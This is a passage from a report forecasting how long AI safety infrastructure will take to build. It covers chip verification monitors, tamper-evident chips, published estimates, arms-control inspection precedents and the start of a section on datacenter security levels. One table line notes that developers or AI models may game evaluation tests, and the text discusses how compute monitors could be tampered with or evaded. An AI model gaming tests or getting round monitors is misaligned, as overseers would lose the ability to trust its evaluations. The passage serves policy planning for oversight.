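| Equipment and development | 10% to 54% | 10% to 200% |
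| Non-standard buildings | 2% to 39% | 4% to 51% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3% to 25% | 6% to 66% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1% to 20% | 3% to 44% |
| Standard buildings | 1% to 4% | 2% to 24% |

Despite their label, the "upper" figures are the average overruns found in past projects, measured from the outline business case, an early stage of approval. The lower figures are what a well-managed project should aim for by the time it awards contracts. Planners start with the upper figure and reduce it as they deal with the known causes of delay. In the Treasury's example, the correction lengthens a specialist hospital's 28-month plan to 38.9 months, which falls to 36.3 once its managers have dealt with some of the risks.

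A secure datacenter would probably count as a non-standard building, a category that includes high-technology facilities. A chip monitor would fall under equipment and development, which covers software and "leading edge projects". A four-year plan would become about five and a half years for the datacenter and just over six for the monitor.

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) still directs officials to these uplifts when their own organisation has no better evidence. But the uplifts come from the engineering firm Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of only 50 projects, so each category rests on few cases. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) compared the 200% cost uplift for IT with the 69% in Oxford Global Projects' newer data, and suggested that the old figure may never have been accurate. The 54% duration figure comes from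 the same 2002 study and covers only the time needed to complete the works, so it makes no allowance for a government that takes three years to authorise them.

Project durations have long received less attention than costs. The Department for Transport's *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004) set uplifts for cost but not for duration, because it lacked the data.

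### The reference class problem

Every project belongs to many classes with different track records. This is called the reference class problem. The monitoring box from the earlier example is an electronic device, a security product, an IT project and part of an arms-control system, and nothing about the box determines which of these classes a forecaster should use.

Average delays can differ widely even among projects of the same type. The 1,471 IT projects in the earlier studies by Flyvbjerg and Budzier ran 55% late on average. Oxford Global Projects reports an average of 28% for 1,318 IT projects worldwide, but 78% for the 36 in the UK. The 28% is lower than the 55% partly because Oxford Global Projects leaves out the top and bottom 5% of results when it calculates averages, but that doesn't explain why the UK projects ran so much later than the rest.

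A narrower class of past projects does not always give a better forecast. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which forecasts became more accurate as the researchers matched more features, but also less reliable, because fewer projects were left to compare. Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough. De Reyck and colleagues wanted better evidence for that number, and asked for a test of the forecasts on projects not used to produce them.

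One sensible rule is to divide a group of past projects only by traits that predict overrun. Oxford Global Projects found that the region and budget of a transport project made no significant difference to its cost overrun. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) similarly reports that the overruns of 245 large dams did not depend on their purpose or wall type. A planner who looked only at earth-fill irrigation dams would therefore have fewer projects to compare, without getting a better forecast.

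That rule can't help when a project has no predecessors. For fusion power plants, Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to use projects from other fields that are as novel and complex as a fusion plant. A verification regime for AI chips needs the same approach. But "as novel and complex" is a matter of judgment, so a forecaster can usually find a class of projects that gives the answer they already had in mind. Planners are also tempted to do the opposite, deciding that their project is unlike any other and ignoring the record. Flyvbjerg calls this uniqueness bias.

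### Four explanations of overrun

A better way to choose is to ask what makes projects late. A class of past projects is a fair comparison if its delays have the same causes as delays in building AI safety infrastructure, even if the projects themselves look different. But researchers disagree about what those causes are.

Flyvbjerg attributes most forecasting inaccuracy to honest optimism and deliberate understatement. He expects optimism to explain more where political pressure is low, and understatement to explain more where it is high. He rejects poor data and imperfect models as the main explanation. If they were the main cause, overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out, but projects on average cost much more than forecast. Forecasts should also have improved as the models did, but 70 years of data show no improvement in the accuracy of transport cost forecasts.

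If optimism is the cause, a past project is a fair comparison only if its forecasters worked from a plan with many steps and made little use of past results. Most estimates for AI safeguards are made this way, although many of the forecasters will not build the safeguards themselves. If deliberate understatement is the cause, a project is a fair comparison only if its promoter gained from approval and did not bear the consequences of delay.

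Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked this whole approach in 2018. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, they described its findings as "fake news" and used the word "myths" 15 times. Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied that their critics had broken all five rules of good practice in the field. The two sides disagree about what causes overruns. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Love and his collaborators argue that complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human foresight explain overruns better than systematic bias does. On this view, estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and large projects use teams of them, which may cancel out individual bias. Flyvbjerg and colleagues maintain that the root cause is behavioural bias, not scope changes or complexity.

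The two views are hard to separate in practice. Suppose a planner leaves out a design change that similar projects nearly always needed. One side could call this optimism and the other a change of scope, but both would expect the project to finish late.

Data from different stages of planning may help separate the effects of bias from those of scope changes. Oxford Global Projects reports that the median cost overrun for railways is 19% whether it is measured from the first outline or from the final business case, but the 80th percentile falls from 121% at the first stage to 60% at the second. It suggests that the median stays constant because early estimates anchor later ones, and that the extreme overruns come from major scope changes, which affect only a minority of projects. Bias would then explain the typical overrun, and scope changes would explain much of the tail.

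This evidence is weaker than it looks. For all six project types (railways, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings, IT, and rolling stock), the 80th percentile for cost is exactly 61 percentage points higher at the first outline than at the final business case. Six separate samples are unlikely to agree so precisely, so the figures probably come from one adjustment applied to all of them. De Reyck and colleagues also found that the median did change between early stages in their own railway data.

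If projects run late because of scope change and complexity, a fair comparison must have requirements about as unsettled as those of AI safeguards, and parts that depend on each other about as much. AI safeguards would then seem likely to run late, because chip designs change while engineers are developing a monitor for them, and each successful attack on a prototype adds a requirement.

The remaining explanation is that clients choose the shortest estimate, which leads to overruns even if nobody is biased. Suppose five firms estimate a job that will take four years, and their errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of one year. The shortest of the five estimates will average about 2.8 years, which is 1.16 standard deviations below the true duration. A client who always picks the shortest estimate will therefore see overruns of about 41%.

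This weakens Flyvbjerg's argument that honest errors would cancel out. They would cancel across all estimates, but his data contain only the projects that somebody chose to build. His point that estimates have not improved is harder to answer, since better models should shrink the errors and therefore the effect of selection.

Selection can also reward dishonest bids. *Reference Class Forecasting and Realistic Tech Contracts* (Bywell, 2017) describes suppliers who win IT contracts with a low price and expect to recover the money as the scope grows, a practice known as "land and expand". Whether the low bids are honest or not, a fair comparison must have a similar number of competing estimates, similar errors in them, and a client who favours the lowest. Nobody has yet held an auction for a chip-verification regime, but a government that funds whichever of ten possible mechanisms has the earliest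 forecast date would produce the same effect.

### Which way safety advocates might err

Deliberate understatement is the account that transfers least easily, because safety advocates have incentives in both directions.

An advocate who wants states to negotiate limits on AI has a reason to give short estimates, because diplomats may not bother to discuss a limit if nobody can check compliance for ten years. An advocate who wants funding this year has a reason to give long ones, because a long lead time means work must start immediately. One person could do both by calling the engineering quick and the whole programme slow, and that might be an honest description, since a prototype takes less time than a working treaty.

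Some people who estimate development times have a stake in the answer. A chip company that dislikes regulation could exaggerate how long a mechanism would take to develop, while a start-up selling the mechanism could promise it unrealistically early. The usual uplifts, which lengthen estimates to correct for optimism, come from projects whose promoters mostly wanted approval and so had reason to underestimate. Applying them to an already inflated estimate would count the delay twice.

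It would help to know what a forecaster was arguing for, because a short estimate from someone arguing for an early start is more credible than the same estimate from someone arguing that a treaty is practical. Published estimates rarely need this check, since their authors openly state the favourable conditions they assume, such as strong political will or serious effort. But when readers repeat the number without the conditions, the effect is much the same as if the author had understated the time.

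Correcting for bias can also create new incentives. Cantarelli and colleagues note that sponsors may submit a lower first estimate if they know it will be raised. A safety institute could likewise submit shorter time estimates if it expected officials to add 50% to each one.

Optimism and scope change seem to apply fairly well to AI safeguards. Selection applies when someone chooses between competing proposals, and deliberate misstatement could make estimates too low or too high. The fairest comparisons are therefore past projects with unsettled requirements, closely connected parts and many parties, whatever was physically built.

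### Candidate classes

*Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives average delays for several kinds of energy project. The table combines these with the figures for IT and buildings from Oxford Global Projects, and with cost overruns from the 2026 paper by Flyvbjerg and colleagues. The ratings of each class's features are rough judgments. The last three rows cover the safeguards themselves.

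| Class | Novelty | Repeatability | Physical content | Who must agree | Adversary | Average delay | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | Low | Very high | High | Few parties | No | 0% | 1% |
| Wind farms | Low | High | High | Few parties | No | 22% | 12% |
| Complex buildings | Medium | Low | High | Several parties | Rarely | 32% | 44% |
| Large IT systems | Medium to high | Low | Low | Several departments or firms | Sometimes | 28% to 78% | 42% to 73% |
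| Nuclear plants | Medium | Low | High | Regulators, funders, local people | Rarely | 65% | 120% |
| Nuclear waste stores | High | Very low | High | As above, often with local opposition | Rarely | Unknown | 233% |
| New weapons | High | Low, then high in production | High | Armed forces, legislature, contractors | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| New regulators | Medium | Low | Low | Legislature, ministries, industry | Firms may resist | Unknown | Unknown |
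| *Chip verification* | High | High for devices, low for the agreement | Medium | Rival states, chip firms | Yes | | |
| *SL5 datacenter* | High | Low at first | High | Company, suppliers, perhaps a government | Yes | | |
| *Evaluation regime* | High | Medium | Low | Developers, governments | Developers or models may game tests | | |

Most of the project classes with good data are poor comparisons for AI safety infrastructure. Solar farms have an excellent record, but they face few of the difficulties that a safeguard would. New weapons are more like chip verification, since an enemy will study them for weaknesses, and new regulators are more like an evaluation regime. However, the datasets behind the table don't cover delays for either. For nuclear waste stores, they give an average cost overrun, based on only 25 projects, but no average delay. The delay can't be estimated from the cost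 overrun, because the two can differ widely. British IT projects, for example, ran 78% over schedule on average but only 9% over budget.

Premise 3 therefore holds better for some parts of a safeguard than for others. There are many precedents for the building that houses a secure datacenter and for the software in a monitor, but few for an agreement between rivals. None of the classes of past projects with a measured delay includes anything like such an agreement.

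### Why repeated modules finish closest to plan

The difference between solar farms and nuclear plants is among the clearest in this field. In the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, 22% of 39 solar farms finished late, compared with 93% of 191 nuclear projects. These figures overlap heavily with Flyvbjerg's own, but other researchers have found the same pattern in costs. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* cites a study by Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues of 401 power plants and transmission projects in 57 countries. Only 39 had no cost overrun, with dams and reactors doing worst and solar and wind farms best.

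Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain this by modularity. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, made and tested in a factory. Workers who install the first row badly can correct the mistake in the second, and they can replace a faulty panel without redesigning its neighbours. A late delivery mostly delays one part of the farm, so problems do not spread as they do in the IT systems described earlier. A nuclear plant offers fewer chances to learn because its builders may make only one or two, and a change to the reactor building can force changes to the pipes, cables and safety case.

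The explanation is plausible, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues haven't tested it statistically. They say they wanted to measure each project type's modularity and compare it with performance, but instead they classified the four types with the lowest overruns as the most modular. Those types also differ from nuclear plants in other ways. A solar farm, for example, is quicker to build, uses familiar technology and faces much lighter safety regulation.

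Project length alone is probably not the reason. Oxford Global Projects found that transport projects with longer plans had larger cost overruns, 13% for three-year projects and 30% for ten-year ones, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for project type. Highly repetitive projects can also run late. Wind farms, for example, average 22% late, and researchers who studied British offshore wind farms recommended adding 30% to the schedule of a new one.

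Modularity helps AI safeguards most after they have been developed. The first monitoring box requires research, even if the hundred-thousandth could be as routine to make as a solar panel. A company could get some of the benefit earlier by designing the box to fit many kinds of server, so that a new chip doesn't require a new box. It could also secure one small datacenter before attempting a large campus. Governments have less scope to work in parts, because half of an agreement between two rivals may have much less than half the value of the whole.

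### A four-year plan under three classes

Suppose a government decides in January 2027 to build a chip-monitoring system, with a plan that has it working in January 2031. Using the delays in Oxford Global Projects, three reference classes give these dates:

| Reference class | Number of projects | Median | Average | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT projects worldwide | 1,318 | January 2031 | February 2032 | April 2033 |
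| Complex buildings | 112 | March 2031 | April 2032 | September 2033 |
| UK IT projects | 36 | January 2033 | February 2034 | August 2036 |

The average dates are two years apart, and the dates at the 80th percentile are more than three years apart. The widest gap is between IT projects worldwide and IT projects in Britain, not between software and construction. Oxford Global Projects checked whether British roads, railways, bridges and tunnels differ from those elsewhere, but it didn't check British IT, and De Reyck and colleagues asked for that check. Until someone does it, the British figure could reflect a real feature of large public systems or just an unusual set of 36 projects.

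Using other classes of project would widen the range. The average delay is zero for solar farms, which would leave the date at January 2031, and 65% for nuclear plants, which would move it to August 2033.

A forecaster can combine several classes of past projects. Cantarelli and colleagues describe methods that give more weight to past projects that more closely resemble the new one. Weighting the three averages in the table equally would give a delay of 46% and a date of November 2032. A forecaster who thinks government systems with many parties are the closest match would give more weight to UK IT and arrive at 2033.

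It may be better to divide the plan instead. HM Treasury advises planners to treat a programme with several types of project as separate projects. Suppose the four years consist of two for developing the monitor, one for installing it and one for getting a rival state to accept it. Adding the Treasury's 54% for equipment and development extends the first two years to 3.1. If installation overruns by as much as the average wind farm does, it takes 1.2 years instead of one. The system would then be installed in spring 2031 instead of January 2030, and if acceptance took only the planned year, the project would finish in spring 2032.

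That last year is the only one we can't correct with these datasets. The closest precedents are arms-control inspectorates, and there are too few to estimate a distribution.

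## Compute verification: estimates and precedents

Published estimates of how long compute verification will take to build range from a few weeks to twelve years. They cover different technologies, from a software update to a redesigned chip, and use different definitions of completion.

### Features already in the chips

The fastest method is a software update. AI chips already have security features that their makers added for commercial reasons. These can block control software that the maker has not signed, and send a signed report of the software the chip is running. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that iPhones use such features to block unauthorised apps and that Google uses them to check its datacenter chips remotely. An update could build on these features to report a chip's location, or to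 make the chip stop working unless its maker or a regulator keeps renewing its licence.

Location checks are the simplest example. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

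A chip company could probably write an update like this in a month or two, but it would not withstand a determined state. Chipmakers designed these features to protect cloud customers from each other, not to protect a chip from an owner who can take it apart in a laboratory. On Nvidia's H100, they also work on only one chip at a time, according to Ansari, while training a frontier model takes thousands. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes firmware, the control software stored on a chip, as the fastest way to get an off-switch, but warns that sophisticated physical attacks might defeat it. Updates are therefore better suited to enforcing export rules on companies than to verifying a treaty between rivals.

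### Monitors around the chips

Engineers can also leave the chips alone and monitor the cables that connect them. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a design that works in five steps:

1. Taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of servers.
2. Each tap turns the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if any of the data changes. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the datacenter's owner keeps the data.
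3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks the owner for the matching data. The owner can't substitute other data, because its hashes would be different.
4. The data goes into an isolated room inside the owner's datacenter, where computers re-run the work, confirm that it gives the same output, and check that it complies with the agreed rules.
5. The room releases only the result, which both sides see.

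Sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction f of the work breaks the rules and the verifier re-runs n randomly chosen pieces, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If one piece of work in a thousand breaks the rules, re-running 3,000 pieces gives a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. This assumes that the records are complete and that re-running a piece that breaks the rules always reveals the violation. Cankaya argues that the system only has to make the expected penalty for cheating larger than the expected gain, rather than make cheating impossible, because a government that wants to cheat in secret fails if the verifier catches it once.

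The design also avoids the long-standing arms control problem that neither side trusts electronics the other could have tampered with. In the isolated room, the owner, the verifier and a third party each have a computer, and nothing leaves unless the computers' results agree. Both sides have to trust only simple parts that can't compute, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

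Some of these parts are ordinary products. The Frankfurt stock exchange's operator, for instance, has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic. But Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that does the necessary hashing, and nobody has built a hardwired version of the device that would remove hidden signals from outgoing traffic. Re-running a calculation is also difficult, because the result can differ slightly on different chips or when the operations run in a different order.

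Cankaya's design requirements are that deployment take "weeks or months, not years" and that the equipment cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. The deployment requirement does not predict when the equipment will be developed.

Some of the weak points are human. Guards and inspectors must keep people from tampering with the taps, since no seal is certain to reveal interference by a capable state. The two sides would also need a way to handle false alarms, because a hash that doesn't match could mean cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. Cankaya doesn't give a procedure for telling these apart, and governments could argue about that more than any other part.

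Monitors of this kind are central to the best-known proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, "Plan A" in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The plan, written as a scenario, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, it depends on a joint regulatory regime with China. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large datacenters that governments could declare, and that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. If the 99% figure is right, monitors in a limited number of buildings could cover nearly all AI computing power, though the remaining 1% of a very large total might still matter.

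### Redesigned chips

The most demanding method is to build the controls into new chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes mechanisms that show outsiders how a developer is training its models from those that enforce a rule. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes the second kind. Thousands of small security blocks would be spread across the chip, and each would disable part of the chip unless the block had an up-to-date licence.

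Ansari puts each block at fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. But judging by experience with smartcards and payment terminals, Ansari suspects that blocks protected against physical attacks would need more than 40,000 each.

The FlexHEG design instead puts all its protection in a single guarded processor beside the AI chip. This is easier to harden, but it creates a single point of failure. All the chip's communications would also have to pass through the processor, and nobody has published a measurement of how much this would slow the chip down.

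How long either design takes depends on how secure it has to be. A tamper-evident device shows signs of interference that an inspector can find later. A tamper-proof device withstands interference or destroys its secrets before an attacker can get them. Ansari argues that tamper-evidence is the right standard for a treaty, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also relies on detecting violations and cannot physically prevent them. Attacking chips one at a time would be too slow and expensive even for a state. Ansari considers a supply chain compromise more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

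This argument depends on inspectors being able to visit. A state that refuses them would have to offer tamper-proof chips instead, which take longer to develop.

### The published estimates

In the CNAS report, Onni Aarne and colleagues estimate that development would take 18 months to four years. They consider three settings, in which the chip's owner is minimally, covertly or openly hostile, and recommend introducing protection in stages: firmware updates, then tamper-evident chips, then tamper-proof ones.

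A forecast posted on an online forum in 2026 builds on the report's figures for those stages. The forecaster estimates that firmware will take months and tamper-evident devices one to four years. For fully tamper-proof chips, the forecaster takes the CNAS range of four to eight years and subtracts a year for progress since 2024. Replacing the chips in major datacenters adds three to five years, for a total of six to twelve. The forecaster describes this as what seems possible, not what seems likely, and adds about another year if the work has to wait for governments to write the policy.

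Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. Their estimate of "within a few years" is for a scheme that combines specialised monitoring hardware in datacenters with a separate datacenter that both sides have verified. They judge that states could not verify rules on datacenter computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about the technical problem, for example that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites, and are optimistic only about how much effort governments will make.

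The shortest forecast is for the narrower goal of slowing AI training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that governments might need about a year to put in place measures such as wiping the memory of servers every few minutes and recomputing their output. Developers would probably need at least a year to find training methods that could cope with these measures, unless AI greatly sped up the research, and governments could use that year to build something better.

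| Estimate | Duration | Finishing point | Assumed effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya | Weeks or months (design target) | Monitors installed, once developed | Parts with existing supply chains |
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | About 1 year | Measures that slow training are in place | Governments act |
| CNAS, January 2024 | 1.5 to 4 years | Hardened chip security developed | Leading chip firms do the work |
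| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | 2 to 5 years | FlexHEG designed and implemented | Political will as after September 11 |
| FlexHEG designers | 2 to 4 years | Devices fitted to existing chips | Smooth integration |
| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | "A few years", or 5 | Datacenter rules verifiable | Serious effort and major investment |
| CNAS with deployment, as Ansari reports it | 5.5 to 8 years | Hardened security on enough chips | Leading chip firms do the work |
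| Forum forecast, 2026 | 3 to 8 years | Tamper-evident devices fitted at major datacenters | Ample funding, cooperative chip firms |
| Forum forecast, 2026 | 6 to 12 years | Tamper-proof chips at major datacenters | Ample funding, cooperative chip firms |

The estimates differ in large part because they have different endpoints. In the CNAS estimate, deployment takes between half and three-quarters of the total time. The last three rows all end with wide deployment, and their ranges all include six to eight years. This overlap is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would provide, because the forum forecast takes its development times from CNAS.

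Most of the remaining disagreement is about how secure the system has to be and whether it needs new chips. Someone who would accept external monitors and regular inspections can reasonably expect a working system years earlier than someone who wants chips that no state can break.

All the estimates assume an effort that nobody had yet promised, so the lead times run from a start date that may be years away.

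### From a new design to most of the world's chips

A change to the chip itself takes more than two years and has to fit into the manufacturer's schedule. Engineers design the circuit, test it in simulation, and send the final layout to a factory. The factory takes months to make the first chips, and any serious fault means correcting the layout and waiting again. Adding a small controller to the circuit board around the chip can take only a few months, because the chip stays the same.

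Nvidia introduces a new generation of datacenter chips every one to two years, and has scheduled its Feynman generation for 2028. If the company decided in January 2027 to change the silicon, the change would probably miss Feynman's launch and reach customers in 2029 at the earliest. Because of this schedule, a security block that is six months late might have to wait for the next generation, although a manufacturer can sometimes include it in a later version of the current one.

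Once every new chip has the mechanism, the older chips remain. If the world's AI computing power grows by a factor g each year and nobody retires any chips, then after t years:

share of computing power on new chips = 1 − g^(−t)

| Growth in computing power | Years until 90% is on new chips | Years until 99% is on new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 65% a year | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Doubles each year | 3.3 | 6.6 |
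| Triples each year | 2.1 | 4.2 |

These growth rates are illustrative, but they show that wide deployment could plausibly take four years. They also show that the time depends heavily on the coverage an agreement requires, since going from 90% to 99% takes as long as reaching 90%.

Once rapid growth has put 90% of computing power on new chips, the other 10% still equals all the computing power the world had when the new chips went on sale. Those old chips could train any model that was possible at that time, and perhaps better ones, because training methods keep improving. An agreement would therefore have to deal with them directly. Governments could require owners to register them, fit them with external devices, keep them in inspected buildings or destroy them.

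External devices avoid most of this wait, which is their main advantage over redesigned chips. But they are easier to interfere with than a mechanism inside the chip, so they need guards and inspections. Installing them is also a large project, since each datacenter has its own cabling, cooling and security rules.

### Where the work stood in late 2026

Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Six of them each appear in two rows of the table because different versions are at different stages.

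| Rating | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 8 | Cloud billing records, export controls, physical inspection |
| Near-term | 7 | Location checks by software, chip registries, customer identity checks |
| Requires R&D | 8 | Counting a chip's operations, proof of how a model was trained, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | 3 | Training runs that several governments must each approve |

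Most of the ready mechanisms are administrative. The mechanisms Ansari considers most necessary for a treaty, such as counting operations on the chip, still require research. Mechanisms labelled ready can also be less reliable than the label suggests. For example, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power draw and network traffic, but only in datacenters whose owners were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works when the owner is trying to evade detection.

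Engineers have begun building the monitors. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects in the summer of 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200s and recomputes some of the work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers for a team of government-funded attackers to test. The attackers control the test plan and publish their results, including the failures. Their independence matters because a developer has an incentive to stop testing its own monitor before it breaks.

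Both projects are at the prototype stage, and a rack is a very small part of a datacenter. Amodo has also graded the 17 engineering workstreams that the Plan A approach needs. According to *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for the same approach, Amodo rated four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain. Those figures add up to 18, so either one of them is wrong or one workstream was counted twice. Even so, at least 12 of the 17 were either not started or not on track.

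Memory wiping is less certain to work. In Amodo's first test, verifiably wiping a single rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes of memory unwiped. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers wipes every few minutes. Keeping storage drives out of the racks might cut the time to about 43 minutes, which is still too slow for that schedule. First tests are often far slower than later versions, so this result reflects the early stage of the work more than its chance of success.

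Work on the FlexHEG has gone less well. In November 2024 it received about $4 million from two philanthropic funders, and its developers demonstrated an early prototype. By early 2026 no FlexHEG project was active. Chip buyers were not asking for the device, and its developers needed much more money than they had. Start-ups such as TamperSec were still developing protective enclosures for existing servers, and these enclosures could later form part of a similar system.

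Probably 50 to 100 people work in the field. About 40 attended a multi-day workshop in Berkeley that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised to agree on what to build. A group this small can't work on 17 engineering problems at once, so the order it chooses will affect the completion date. But demand for its work may be growing. According to Amodo, on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development.

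The CNAS estimate is now old enough to check. Eighteen months from January 2024 was July 2025, and four years will be January 2028.

Nvidia's location tool, which is part of the first stage, is in use. The operating licence that CNAS proposed for the same stage is not in general use. The early date for hardened security has passed without a product, and in April 2026 Ansari still rated the main mechanisms as needing research. The late date is 13 months away, and a chip that is not already in design is very unlikely to meet it.

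CNAS estimated how long the work would take once leading firms made a serious effort, and there is little sign that they have started, so this is not an overrun. If they began in January 2027 and the estimate were accurate, they would finish development between mid-2028 and January 2031, and enough chips would have the mechanism between mid-2032 and January 2035. Those dates are three years later than if the firms had started when the report came out. All of the measurable delay so far comes from not starting, though the estimate may still be too short.

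### How quickly arms inspectors got to work

None of these forecasts covers the time governments would need to negotiate an agreement and come to rely on it. The closest precedents are in arms control, where this took between a few months and several decades.

The fastest was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. They signed it in December 1987, and it came into force in June 1988. The treaty allowed inspections to begin 30 days later and required each side to finish checking the other's declared sites within 90 days. Both sides met these dates. The United States had created its inspection agency in January 1988, less than six months before the first inspectors left.

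The Chemical Weapons Convention was slower to start. Governments began signing it in January 1993, and it could have taken effect two years later if enough of them had ratified it. The 65th ratification, which set the date, came only in October 1996, so the convention took effect in April 1997. Its inspectors were ready by then and began work within about two months. The convention allowed ten years to destroy the weapons, with a possible extension of five. The United States took more than 26 years, about 160% longer than the original ten, and finished destroying its stockpile in July 2023.

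The IAEA was founded in 1957 and carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway. Over the following decade it extended its inspections to larger reactors and other kinds of plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. In 1993 the agency began a programme to strengthen its methods, planning to finish in two years. Its board approved some changes in 1995, but did not approve the model agreement that gave inspectors wider access until May 1997. Each state then had to accept that agreement separately, and some states with nuclear industries, including Brazil, still had not done so by 2025.

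The nuclear test ban is the slowest case. Governments began signing the treaty in September 1996, and it could have taken effect two years later, but it still has not. The 44 states named in it must all ratify it first, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, are not currently parties. After 30 years, the treaty's monitoring network of 337 stations and laboratories is about 90% complete.

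| Regime | Planned | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| INF missile inspections | First inspections in July 1988, all declared sites by the end of August | On time |
| Chemical weapons inspectorate | In force in January 1995 at the earliest | In force in April 1997, with inspections from June |
| Stronger IAEA safeguards | Two years from 1993 | Model agreement in May 1997 |
| Test ban monitoring | In force in September 1998 at the earliest, with the network ready | Not in force; network about 90% complete |

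The INF Treaty was set up quickly, partly because its inspectors did not need new technology. They visited listed bases to count and measure missiles, which are large and hard to mistake for anything else. Only two governments had to agree, and both wanted the treaty. The test ban needed agreement from 44 governments, and it required monitoring stations in some of the most remote places on Earth.

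The comparison also depends on whether the count starts when talks open or when the treaty is signed. INF inspections began less than seven months after the signing, but more than six years after talks opened in November 1981. The two sides did not negotiate for about 16 months of that period, after the Soviet Union walked out in November 1983. An estimate of when AI inspectors could start work should include the time from the opening of talks, unless the governments have already settled the main terms.

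The test ban network shows that infrastructure can be useful before it is complete or its treaty is in force. It detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, when many of its stations were still missing. Governments also prepared early, with an international group of seismologists starting to design a shared monitoring system in 1976, twenty years before the treaty opened for signature.

Demonstrating verification methods has been much quicker than getting them accepted. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States did not ratify it for years, partly because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, less than a year after they had agreed to try. Amodo names this exercise, the Joint Verification Experiment,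 as a model for AI. The experiment helped, but the treaty took effect only in December 1990, two years after the experiment and sixteen after the signing.

Electronics have caused the longest delays. Even under the INF Treaty, the American X-ray scanner for checking missiles at a Soviet factory entered service only in early 1990, about a year and a half after inspectors arrived. Verifying nuclear warheads is harder. An inspector wants proof that an object is a real warhead, while its owner wants to keep the design secret, so both sides must trust the device that measures it. Cankaya reports that researchers have tried to build such devices for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

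AI verification has the same problem on a larger scale. A warhead detector gives a yes-or-no answer about one object, whereas Cankaya expects an AI monitoring system to screen millions of pieces of work each day without revealing the model or its users' data. Cankaya proposes letting each side use its own computers and compare the results. This seems more promising than another attempt to build a chip everyone trusts, but no two rival states have tried comparing results this way.

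These precedents suggest different lead times for different parts of an AI agreement. Counting chips and inspecting declared datacenters is fairly similar to INF inspections, and two willing governments could probably begin within a year of signing. Checking what the chips are computing is more like verifying warheads. Inspectors can't observe a training run by walking through a datacenter, so they would depend on electronics that both governments accept.

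This small sample is also biased, because nearly all the cases are agreements that governments reached. In 2001, after more than six years of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty that bans biological weapons, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

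## Secure datacenters: estimates and precedents

A company can build a secure datacenter without a rival state's consent, so the project should be easier to schedule than a treaty inspectorate. Much of the work is ordinary construction, which the AI industry does very fast. The chips and staff vetting take longer, and someone must then show that the finished site is as secure as its designers intended.

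### The five security levels

The usual scale for security levels comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and from government. RAND defines each level by the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
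|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
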